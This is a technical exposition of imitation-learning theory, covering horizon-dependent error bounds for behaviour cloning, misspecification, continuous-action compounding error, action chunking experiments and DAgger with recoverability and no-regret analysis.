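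The result of Rajaraman and colleagues belongs in the bottom right cell. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and a separate rule for each step, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|H}$ deterministic policies, so $\log|\Pi| = H|\mathcal{S}|\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Substituting this and $R = H$ into the general bound gives their rate, apart from the factor $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. If the policy uses the same rule at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is only $|\mathcal{S}|\log|\mathcal{A}|$, and the bound has one fewer factor of $H$.

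The linear growth in the bottom left cell is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues show this with an environment in which each episode starts in one of two states and stays there. The rare state comes up about once in $56n$ episodes, so the demonstrations almost certainly miss it. Two possible experts differ only in that state, and a learner that guesses wrong can lose the reward at all $H$ steps. The average loss is of order $H/n$ even if the learner can question the expert during training, because the learner cannot choose the starting state. Interaction can still help under other assumptions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies one such case, in which the expert's feedback is noisy.

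These bounds describe how the difficulty scales but are far too loose to predict how many demonstrations a real network needs. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 million if every setting counts as a different policy. With $R = 1$, the bound then guarantees nothing until there are nearly 90 million demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also give versions for infinite classes, which treat policies as the same if they behave almost identically, but the number of distinct policies is then hard to calculate for large networks.

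Even when the steps share parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ can also grow with the horizon $H$. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analyses agents that learn to work at a computer's command line by imitating a teacher. It counts two policies as different only if they behave differently within the first $H$ decisions. Longer demonstrations can reveal differences that don't appear in shorter ones, so the number of policies the learner must tell apart can grow with $H$.

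### Experts that act at random

Cloning is harder when the expert doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation, as is true of people and of language models that sample their tokens. For example, an expert in a one-step task might toss a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0. After 100 demonstrations, the clone's estimate of the coin's probability is typically off by five percentage points, so its expected return is about 0.05 above or below the expert's. Halving this error takes 400 demonstrations, whereas with a deterministic expert, doubling the number of demonstrations would halve the bound on the error.

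Foster and colleagues proved that the loss for a random expert is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. At each step, one takes the variance in expected return that comes from the choice of action, and then adds these variances over the episode. For a deterministic expert $\sigma^2$ is zero, which leaves the faster rate. It never exceeds the variance of the expert's total return, so it is at most $R^2$ at any horizon.

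With sparse rewards and parameter sharing, as is usually the case when a language model's answer is graded only as right or wrong, the bound therefore still has no separate dependence on $H$. The bound is also tighter for reliable experts. The variance of the return is about 0.01 for an expert that is right 99% of the time, compared with 0.25 for one that is right half the time, so the limit on the first term is five times smaller for the more reliable expert.

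With dense rewards, the first term can be as large as $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so keeping the loss below a fixed amount of reward again requires a number of demonstrations proportional to $H^2$, even with parameter sharing. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. The number of demonstrations falls to order $H$ if no single action can change the expert's expected return by more than a fixed amount.

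Rajaraman and colleagues had found a faster rate for stochastic experts, $|\mathcal{S}|H^2\log(n)/n$, in problems with finitely many states. Their rate bounds the average loss over all the datasets the learner might receive. In the coin example that average is exactly zero, because the clone chooses the good action too often after some datasets and too rarely after others, and these errors cancel. The slower rate describes what can happen with the single dataset an engineer has.

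### What happened in experiments

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained clones on tasks whose length they could vary. In each task the expert was a neural network. The clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was at most 1.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right without falling. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies and the policy sees only the screen. Both experts had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers made them deterministic by having them always take the average action in Walker2d and the most probable one in BeamRider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss in Walker2d hardly depended on the horizon,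 and in BeamRider it fell slightly as episodes got longer. This is probably because a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule.

Because of the rescaling, a flat curve means that the clone loses a constant share of the expert's return, so its loss in the original units grows linearly with episode length. This is good evidence against quadratic growth in these two games, but they are favourable cases because a longer episode requires no new skill. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the worst case for such actions is exponential growth.

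On the language task, by contrast, the loss rose with $H$ when the number of demonstrations was fixed. A small transformer received the beginning of a string made up of three kinds of brackets and had to close every open bracket in the right order using exactly $H$ more symbols. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues describe performance on this task as largely independent of $H$ in their introduction, but their detailed results show the increase.

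They attribute the rise to the difficulty of the task, since longer strings require a more complex policy. As evidence, they found that the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, a common rough measure of a network's complexity, increased with $H$. In a simple driving game with obstacles, both the complexity and the loss rose only slightly. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because the measure is crude and any other cause that grew with $H$ would produce the same pattern. The bracket task is probably more relevant to training language models, since long answers usually require a more complex policy than short ones.

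A clone's performance can sometimes be estimated without running it. In Walker2d, log loss on held-out demonstrations closely tracked the clone's reward. When the researchers trained with squared loss instead, final performance was similar, but some clones with almost the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards. The estimated Hellinger distance tracked reward well with both training losses.

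### When no policy in the class matches the expert

All of these guarantees for log loss assume realizability. In practice, developers often train a small model to imitate a much larger one that it cannot match exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens then. They asked for a guarantee of the form

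$$D_{\mathsf H}^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^{E}}) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathsf H}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^{E}}) + \text{sampling error}$$

The minimum is the squared distance from the expert to the closest policy in the class. The sampling error vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows, but the factor $C$ remains. If $C$ is a constant, the learner does nearly as well as the class allows at any horizon $H$. With log loss, $C$ has been found to grow in proportion to $H$, and in extreme cases it is infinite.

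A made-up example shows why. Suppose one expert episode in 1,000 is unusual, and the class contains just two policies. Policy A is perfect in normal episodes, but in unusual ones it gives the expert's action a probability of one half at every step. Policy B is perfect in unusual episodes, but in normal ones it gives the expert's first action a probability of one half. Policy A is the better clone because it can fail in only one episode in 1,000, whereas B makes a mistake in about half.

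At long horizons, B has the lower log loss. Each time a policy gives the expert's action probability one half, its loss rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. B's extra loss is about 0.69 per episode at any horizon, while A's is $0.69H$ in one episode out of 1,000, or $0.00069H$ on average. Once $H$ is above about 1,000, A has the higher average loss and the learner selects B. More demonstrations make this more certain. If A gave the expert's action zero probability in unusual episodes, a single demonstration of such an episode would rule A out at any horizon.

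Rohatgi and colleagues looked for ways to reduce $C$ and found that each has a price:

| Method | Factor $C$ | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | About $H\log W$ | None beyond ordinary training |
| Log loss mixed with the expert's probabilities | About $H$ | Requires the expert's probabilities as well as its actions |
| Rho-estimator | Constant | Impractical to compute |
| Prediction in blocks of $K$ tokens | About $H/K$ | Time and data grow exponentially with $K$ |

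Here $W$ is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and the probability that any policy in the class assigns to it. The log-loss factors also get worse if the guarantee must hold with very high probability. Training several clones on separate parts of the data and selecting the best with a rho-estimator removes that problem with little overhead.

The rho-estimator, a method from statistics, compares each policy with its strongest alternative over complete episodes. It replaces the logarithm with a bounded score, so a few unusual episodes can't outweigh all the others. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to avoid the growth with $H$. However, the estimator is hard to compute because it has to search for the best policy and its strongest alternative at the same time.

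Changing the loss function for individual tokens cannot solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for any method that sums a separate loss for each step, $C$ is at least of order $H$ in some cases, even with unlimited data. This result has limited practical importance because it applies to classes without parameter sharing, and in its example the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$. At $H = 100$, even a hundred times that is far too small to notice. The growth they proved for ordinary log loss is more worrying because it also occurs when the best policy is not extremely close to the expert.

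They also investigated whether a completely different algorithm could be both fast and accurate. For a simple language model in which only the last layer is trainable, they showed that no efficient algorithm can make $C$ grow more slowly than every fixed power of $H$. The proof assumes that it is hard to recover a secret set of positions in a string of bits from noisy reports of whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions. The result does not rule out an efficient algorithm with a $C$ of order $\sqrt{H}$, for example.

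Predicting blocks of tokens partly avoids the barrier. In the same simple model with a two-token vocabulary, choosing blocks of ten tokens for a 1,000-token text reduces $C$ from about 1,000 to about 100. The bound on lost return falls by less, because it is proportional to the distance, not its square. If the maximum return is 1 and the best policy's squared distance is one in a million, the bound falls from about 0.03 to 0.01, ignoring constants and sampling error.

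## Why are continuous actions harder to clone?

A language model picks its next token from a finite list, so a clone can reproduce its expert's choice exactly. A robot's motor command is a real number, and a clone will almost never match it exactly. The guarantees for discrete actions depend on exact agreement, so they don't cover even a steering error of a thousandth of a degree. Errors this small can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that would return to a stable state on their own.

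### Why a near miss counts as a complete failure

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie consider an expert whose action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. After $n$ exact examples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right action, or 0.001 after 1,000 examples. But in the worst case its prediction is almost never exactly right, so its 0-1 loss stays at 1 no matter how many examples it has, and the $H^2\varepsilon$ bound guarantees nothing.

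The Hellinger distance has the same defect. If the expert always steers 3.2 degrees at the start of an episode and the clone always steers 3.2001, they never produce the same episode, so the squared distance between their distributions over episodes is 2, the maximum. The horizon-free result of Foster and colleagues therefore gives no useful guarantee for a deterministic expert with continuous actions.

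Rounding the actions makes them discrete again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a bound for log loss on rounded actions that grows only with the square of $H$, but the proof assumes that the dynamics are stable and the rounded policies vary smoothly. The paper also concludes that dividing the range into bins is generally better than learning a rounding scheme from data, especially when the expert is deterministic.

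A more natural measure of error is the distance between the clone's action and the expert's. Let $\Delta$ be the sum of the typical distances at each of the $H$ steps of an expert's episode. Enough data can make $\Delta$ small, but a small $\Delta$ guarantees a good return only if the clone's deviations do not grow.

### Stable systems and unstable clones

Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this idea. If two copies of the system start a distance $\delta$ apart and receive the same actions, they must be at most $B\lambda^t\delta$ apart after $t$ steps, where $B \geq 1$ and $\lambda < 1$. The effect of a disturbance to an action must fade at the same rate. With $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, for example, a deviation shrinks to about a third of its size or less in ten steps.

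If the system is stable with the clone in control, the lost return is at most

$$\frac{B}{1-\lambda}\,(2+L)\,\Delta$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the clone's action changes with the state. For $B = 1$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, this is $30\Delta$ at any horizon.

Unfortunately, a system can be stable when left alone, and stable with the expert in control, but unstable with the clone in control. The clone reacts to its own deviations, and its reactions can make them larger. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this can happen to any learner whose policies are *simple*, meaning that the action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise that has the same distribution in every state. They constructed a family of problems in which some learner achieves an action error of order $\Delta_n$ from $n$ demonstrations, but every simple learner faces a problem where it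 loses at least

$$c_1 \min\{1.05^H \Delta_n,\; c_2\}$$

Here $c_1$ does not depend on $H$ or $n$, and $c_2$ depends only on how smooth the clone's policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. If $\Delta_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the learner needs twice as many demonstrations for every 14 extra steps. The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, even if it knows the reward function.

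### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one version, the state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the action has two components, $u$ and $v$. The next state is

| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ | Expert's $u$ | Expert's $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.5x + 0.75y + u$ | $-0.75x + v$ | $-1.5x - 0.75y$ | $0.75x$ |
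| System B | $-0.875x + 0.75y + u$ | $v$ | $0.875x - 0.75y$ | $0$ |

Each system is stable without control, and its expert brings the state to zero in one step. But every demonstration in this part of the state space has $x = 0$. Both experts then choose $u = -0.75y$ and $v = 0$, so the data are identical. The clone learns how to respond to $y$ but not to $x$.

Near zero, a smooth clone that has learned the response to $y$ must choose roughly $u = ax - 0.75y$ for some number $a$. Substituting this into the table shows that each step multiplies $x$ by $1.5 + a$ in system A and by $a - 0.875$ in system B. A deviation shrinks only if the multiplier is between $-1$ and $1$. No value of $a$ achieves this in both systems, because A requires $a$ to be between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, and B requires it to be between $-0.125$ and $1.875$. Whatever $a$ is, $|x|$ grows by at least 18.75% per step in one of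 the systems, so a deviation of one millionth exceeds 1 within 81 steps.

A clone that ignores $x$ ($a = 0$) fails in system A, even though the system is stable without control. It is stable because a deviation in $x$ changes $y$, which then pushes $x$ back. The clone correctly copies the expert's response to $y$, but that response cancels the push.

The initial deviation comes from another part of the state space, where half of the episodes start and the expert's action is a complicated function that the clone can learn only approximately. The expert lands exactly on $x = 0$ at the next step, while the clone lands slightly to one side, in a state that no demonstration contains. A clone could stay stable by doing nothing, but it would fail to copy the response to $y$, and more data would not reduce that error. The constant $c_2$ comes from this error.

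When Simchowitz and colleagues trained clones on a system of this kind, rollout error rose during training while the loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies, because the system's stability kept the effects of the random actions from accumulating.

### More complicated policies and more varied data

The theorem does not cover policies that are abrupt, have memory or use more elaborate randomness. These features can help, as in a one-dimensional example. Suppose the next state is either $2x + u$ or $-2x + u$, and the clone does not know which. A smooth response $u = kx$ at least doubles the deviation at every step in one of the two cases. But a clone that alternates between $u = -2x$ and $u = 2x$ brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of those actions cancels the first term. A clone with memory can work out the sign of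 that term from the result of its first action.

Choosing between the same two actions by coin toss also works well. Each toss is equally likely to remove the deviation for good or to make it four times larger. If the deviation starts at one millionth and the cost of any step is capped at 1, the expected cost at each step never exceeds about 0.001. A deterministic clone can get a similar effect by switching abruptly between the two actions as the size of $x$ changes.

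These policies rely on the structure of one example, so they are not general remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of random policies whose average action is smooth, the worst-case error still either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly than the training error as data accumulate. Their error measure gives extra weight to rare, severe failures.

More varied data are a more dependable solution. If the expert's states include small deviations in every direction, the performance loss of an ordinary smooth clone grows only linearly with $H$, apart from a small term for states at the edge of the data. This requires the expert to stabilise the system, but the system need not be stable by itself. In the earlier example, demonstrations with a nonzero $x$ would show whether the clone was in system A or system B.

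For systems that are unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on end, varied data can be essential. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that with ordinary demonstrations every algorithm, even one that uses memory, randomness or abrupt switching, can face a loss of order $2^H\Delta_n$, up to a fixed limit. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 steps. The proof requires the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of $H$, so the tricks for the one-dimensional example do not contradict it.

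### Adding noise to the demonstrations

One way to get more varied data is to add random noise to each of the expert's actions just before the robot carries it out, but record the action the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, and the clone can learn from those corrections.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this can prevent exponential growth even if the system is unstable without control. They assumed that the expert stabilises the system, that the dynamics and policies are smooth, and that the noise is not too large. If half of the demonstrations contain noise and half do not, the squared distance between the clone's path and the expert's is at most of order

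$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2} \times \text{squared action error on the demonstrations}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise.

The noise does not need to resemble the clone's particular mistakes, because both enter the system through its actions and so push the state in much the same directions. The noise moves the state furthest in the directions in which small errors grow fastest, so the clone gets the most data there.

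The clean demonstrations matter because noise can shift the expert's average path, so a clone trained only on noisy episodes may retain an error that more data cannot remove. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one is worse. In tests with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Zhang and colleagues found that recording the noisy action ruined performance at high noise levels, while recording the intended action improved it. Their method collected all its data before training but did about as well as DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner visits.

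The general idea is older. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) lists related methods going back to DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, and Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose. Choosing the amount of noise is difficult in practice. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) generates recovery examples from existing demonstrations and sets the noise according to the policy's measured error, which worked as well as testing a range of noise levels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may still be unwelcome on a real robot doing delicate work.

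### Action chunking

Most modern robot policies use action chunking, in which the policy predicts several future actions from one observation and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. The robot therefore acts for up to a second without using new sensor readings. Action chunking often makes cloned policies much more successful, even though control engineers usually advise against acting this way.

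Zhang and colleagues proved that chunking can prevent deviations from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself. During a chunk, the clone cannot react to its own deviations, and the system's stability shrinks them. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step, and the clone's next reaction could make it up to five times larger. After 16 steps, the deviation is below a fifth of its original size, so even a fivefold increase leaves it smaller than it was at the start. With long enough chunks, the squared distance from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared training error, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with quantities such as how sharply the policy reacts.

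The robot must carry out the whole chunk, because a clone that predicts ten actions but uses only the first can still react at every step. The theorem also assumes that the clone's planned actions would stabilise some simulated version of the system, though this version need not resemble the real one.

Robot arms often satisfy the stability condition because the policy only sends target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. In Tool Hang, a simulated assembly task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

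The controller's settings also affect how much the clone's errors matter. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) found that, in a simple model with independent random errors, the variance of the arm's position error is proportional to the controller's stiffness divided by its damping. A soft, heavily damped controller can therefore give better results than a stiff one even if the clone's held-out loss is higher. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) notes that the chunking theorem assumes one fixed rate of decay, while in real tasks the system may amplify an error, absorb it or carry it forward.

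### Does chunking work by shortening the horizon?

A popular explanation for why chunking helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer opportunities to go wrong. A policy that chooses ten actions at a time makes only 60 decisions in a 600-step episode. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) tested this explanation by comparing chunking with *delayed policies*, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy uses old information, as chunking does, without reducing the number of decisions.

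The main test used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. All the policies were diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and they were trained to predict 20 actions from camera images. Delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for policies that chose one action at a time from the latest image. Making fewer decisions therefore cannot be the main reason chunking succeeds on these tasks.

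Part of the explanation is that people do not act on the current image alone. The policy predicted a person's action most accurately from an observation ten steps old, or half a second at the recording rate of 20 steps per second. People also pause, as when demonstrators opening a drawer stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that receives only the current image cannot tell how long it has been waiting, but one that uses an image from before the pause can learn when to move.

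Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation, however, between how much a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped. They therefore also examined compounding error. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, they proved that a policy acting on the current state can lose an amount of order $2^H$ times its training error. With chunks of $k$ steps, or a delay of $k$ steps, the bound is of order

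$$(k+1)^{H/k}$$

times the training error. At $H = 100$ and $k = 20$, that is about four million instead of $10^{30}$. These numbers are far too large to predict real performance, but the equal bounds for chunking and delay support the idea that old observations help because the clone has had less time to drift. This only works if the policy can predict the expert's later actions accurately from an earlier state.

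On four harder tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, chunking beat any fixed delay, so delay did not explain all of chunking's benefit. The table gives success rates in percent at the best chunk length or delay for each method.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
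| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

To explain the gap, Lazzati and colleagues proposed that chunking acts as an *implicit ensemble*, combining several predictors whose mistakes differ. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. A chunked rollout uses each of these predictions in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one. Choosing a new random delay at every step recovered most of the difference. On a real robot arm, random delays matched or exceeded chunking in three tasks.

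The ensemble explanation fits these results but may be incomplete. Averaging the predictions, a standard way to use an ensemble, had a success rate of only 42.2% on Tool Hang, compared with 71.8% for random delays. The randomness itself seems to help, as it did in the coin-tossing example. Training several separate networks raised success further, from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport.

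The results also depend on how often the policy acts. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking. Treating each group of five actions as a single unit improved performance greatly, perhaps because people do not revise their movements as often as 50 times a second.

### Testing compounding error with expert corrections

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal et al., 2026) emphasises the demonstrators' memory even more. Its policies received only the two most recent images and always predicted 15 actions, but the researchers varied how many the robot carried out before predicting again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from an automated expert that used no more history than the policy, executing one action at a time was best or nearly so. When the researchers added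 pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the automated expert on a furniture assembly task, executing more actions between predictions became useful again.

They used the same assembly task to test compounding error. They ran policies trained on 200 demonstrations, found the point where each failed attempt went wrong, and had the expert take over from there. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data and repeated the process three times. If compounding error were the main reason for executing several actions at once, the corrections should have made executing fewer at once much more favourable. The corrections had only a slight effect when the expert had no extra memory, and no noticeable effect when it did. They fixed missed insertions, but the policy still repeated alignment movements without moving on, because the corrections contained the same history-dependent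 behaviour as the original demonstrations.

This is a failure of realizability, because the expert's policy depends on the past and no policy that receives only two images can match it. More memory should help, and Zeng and colleagues found that it did. With 1,000 demonstrations from the automated expert with memory, policies that received 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, against 90.6% for the best two-image policy. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best eight-image policy, which executed two actions at a time, succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 75% for the best two-image policy, which executed eight at a time. Each policy had only 20 attempts, so that difference could be due to chance.

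These findings conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even with a deterministic expert that had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the clones in that experiment had too little data, or that discarding the expert's failed attempts made the remaining demonstrations depend on the past. Their own results support the first explanation. With 100 demonstrations, executing four actions at a time worked best even when the expert had no memory, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more, and Zhang and colleagues had used 50 or 100. The amount of data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues found a larger role for compounding error, since Libero-90 has only 50 demonstrations per task.

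## What is gained when the expert labels the states the learner visits?

Adding noise to demonstrations produces some of the states a clone may drift into, but the engineer must choose the noise in advance. A more direct method is to let the learner act, record the states it visits, and ask the expert for the right action in each. If the expert could quickly recover from any single mistake, the lost return then grows only linearly with the horizon, even if the learner can never match the expert exactly. If a single mistake is fatal, the extra labels may not help.

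### From forward training to DAgger

Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms of this kind in the 2010 paper that contains the quadratic bound. *Forward training* learns a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns from the expert's actions in the starting states and runs for one step. The expert labels the states it reaches, the second policy learns from those labels, and the process continues until there are $H$ policies. Each policy trains on exactly the states it will encounter in use, so there is no covariate shift. But the one-minute drive with 600 decisions would need 600 policies, trained one after another, and the engineer could not stop early.

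SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert choosing every action and gradually replaces it with learned policies. Each round trains a new policy on the expert's actions in the states the current mixture visits, then gives that policy a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's remaining probability of choosing an action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the expert still chooses 35% of the actions after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. At the end, the engineer removes the expert and rescales the other probabilities. The controller uses the same mixture at every time step, but picks one of its policies at random for each action. Ross and colleagues point out that some of these policies are worse than others, which can make the controller unstable.

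Their own algorithm, DAgger (from "dataset aggregation"), produces a single deterministic policy:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first policy by ordinary cloning.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states. These answers are only labels, and the learner's own actions decide where the rollout goes.
4. Add the labelled states to all the data collected so far.
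5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In a common variant, the expert chooses each action in round $i$ with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner chooses otherwise. This keeps weak early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach. The theory requires the average of $\beta_i$ across rounds to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

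### Swapping the expert for the learner one step at a time

The guarantee depends on a recoverability constant $u$. This is the most return that one wrong action can cost, in any state the learner reaches, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $h$ of the learner's own rollout, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average over all steps. (In the quadratic bound, $\varepsilon$ was the error rate in the expert's states.)

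Now let $J_h$ be the expected return when the learner controls the first $h$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's return, $J_H$ is the learner's, and the difference between them is a sum of single swaps:

$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(J_{h-1} - J_h\big)$$

1. The two returns in each bracket differ only in who acts at step $h$. The learner controls every earlier step in both cases, so both arrive at step $h$ with the learner's own distribution of states.
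2. The expert controls every later step in both cases. If the learner and the expert choose the same action at step $h$, the swap costs nothing.
3. If they choose different actions, which happens with probability $\varepsilon_h$, the swap costs at most $u$.
4. Adding up the swaps gives

$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} u\,\varepsilon_h \;=\; uH\varepsilon$$

The error rate here also covers the states that follow a mistake, unlike in the proof for cloning. Each mistake therefore adds only the damage that the expert could not have undone.

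### A car that can steer back and a car over a cliff

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses three tiny decision problems to show how much depends on $u$. One works like a car that is either in its lane or on the hard shoulder, and loses 1 unit of return for each step on the shoulder. The expert drives straight in the lane and steers back from the shoulder in one step, so $u = 1$. Suppose a blurred camera image makes the learner swerve onto the shoulder once in 1,000 steps, however much data it has.

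The expert never leaves the lane, so a clone is trained only on the action "straight". On the shoulder it may keep going straight until the episode ends. A clone that does so loses about 4.9 units on average over 100 steps, the same as in the earlier cliff example. DAgger's dataset soon includes the shoulder, labelled "steer back". Each swerve then lasts one step, and the average loss is about 0.1. If steering back took five steps, $u$ would be 5 and the loss about 0.5.

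If the shoulder were a cliff, a wrong action at the first step would lose all 100 units even if the expert then took over, so $u = H$ and the bound would again be $H^2\varepsilon$. The learner would still lose about 4.9 units, because no label can bring the car back up. The expert would also waste time labelling states at the bottom of the cliff.

Similar results hold for the number of demonstrations. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $n$ episodes, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a loss of order $u|\mathcal{S}|H/n$ for DAgger, compared with $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/n$ for cloning. Foster and colleagues note that this advantage disappears in the worst case, when $u$ is of order $H$. But *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole trajectories needs no more data than cloning, even without recoverability.

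Without the blurred image in the car example, the learner could eventually copy the expert perfectly and would never see the shoulder. Spencer and colleagues argue that many standard benchmarks are this easy. With 25 expert episodes, their clones averaged 5,349 points in Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496. The gap was larger for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot (3,353 against 4,186). Spencer and colleagues consider new expert labels essential when the policy class does not contain the expert and the learner reaches states the expert never visits. If the expert occasionally visits all those states, a simulator may be enough, because it shows which existing demonstrations deserve more weight.

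### Why ordinary supervised learning is not enough

The bound $uH\varepsilon$ applies to any policy that has a low error rate on the states it visits, but it gives no method for finding one. A supervised learner can minimise error on a fixed distribution of states. In DAgger, each newly trained policy visits a different distribution, so low error on the collected data does not guarantee low error in the next rollout.

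Suppose one policy drifts to the left of the road and errs in 10% of the states there, while another drifts to the right and errs in 10% of the states on that side. Neither errs on the other's side. After a rollout on the left, the policy that drifts right fits the data better, and a rollout on the right then offsets this advantage. If training alternates between the two, each policy has an error rate of 5% on the combined data but 10% in its own rollouts.

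*Online learning* studies this kind of problem. In each round $i$, the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$ before seeing that round's loss function $\ell_i$, which an adversary may have chosen. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret $\gamma_N$ approaches zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows.

Ross and colleagues let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of policy $\pi$ in the states that $\pi_i$ visits. The learner's loss in each round is then the error of its policy in that policy's own states, which is what the recoverability bound requires. The best of the $N$ policies is at least as good as their average, so

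$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} + \gamma_N$$

and the lost return is at most $uH(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N)$. The engineer gets a good policy without ever having to predict which states it will visit.

Training on all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each new batch then changes the policy less than the one before, which rules out the endless switching seen in the example. The regret shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so its contribution falls to a constant after a number of rounds proportional to $uH$. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that strong convexity is a stronger assumption than those of earlier reductions, which required only a good classifier. The loss of a deep network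 is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee does not strictly cover most current uses of DAgger.

The other term, $\varepsilon_N$, is the error of the best policy in the class on all the states collected. It can stay large no matter how many labels the expert provides. This can happen, for example, when the expert relies on memory the learner lacks, as in the assembly task of Zeng and colleagues.

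### What the expert has to do

DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do in states the expert would never have reached. This is hard for people. A driver labelling a DAgger rollout has to turn a steering wheel that does not control the car, and Spencer and colleagues consider such rapid labelling without feedback impractical in many settings. The learner also has to carry out its mistaken actions while collecting data, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a motorway.

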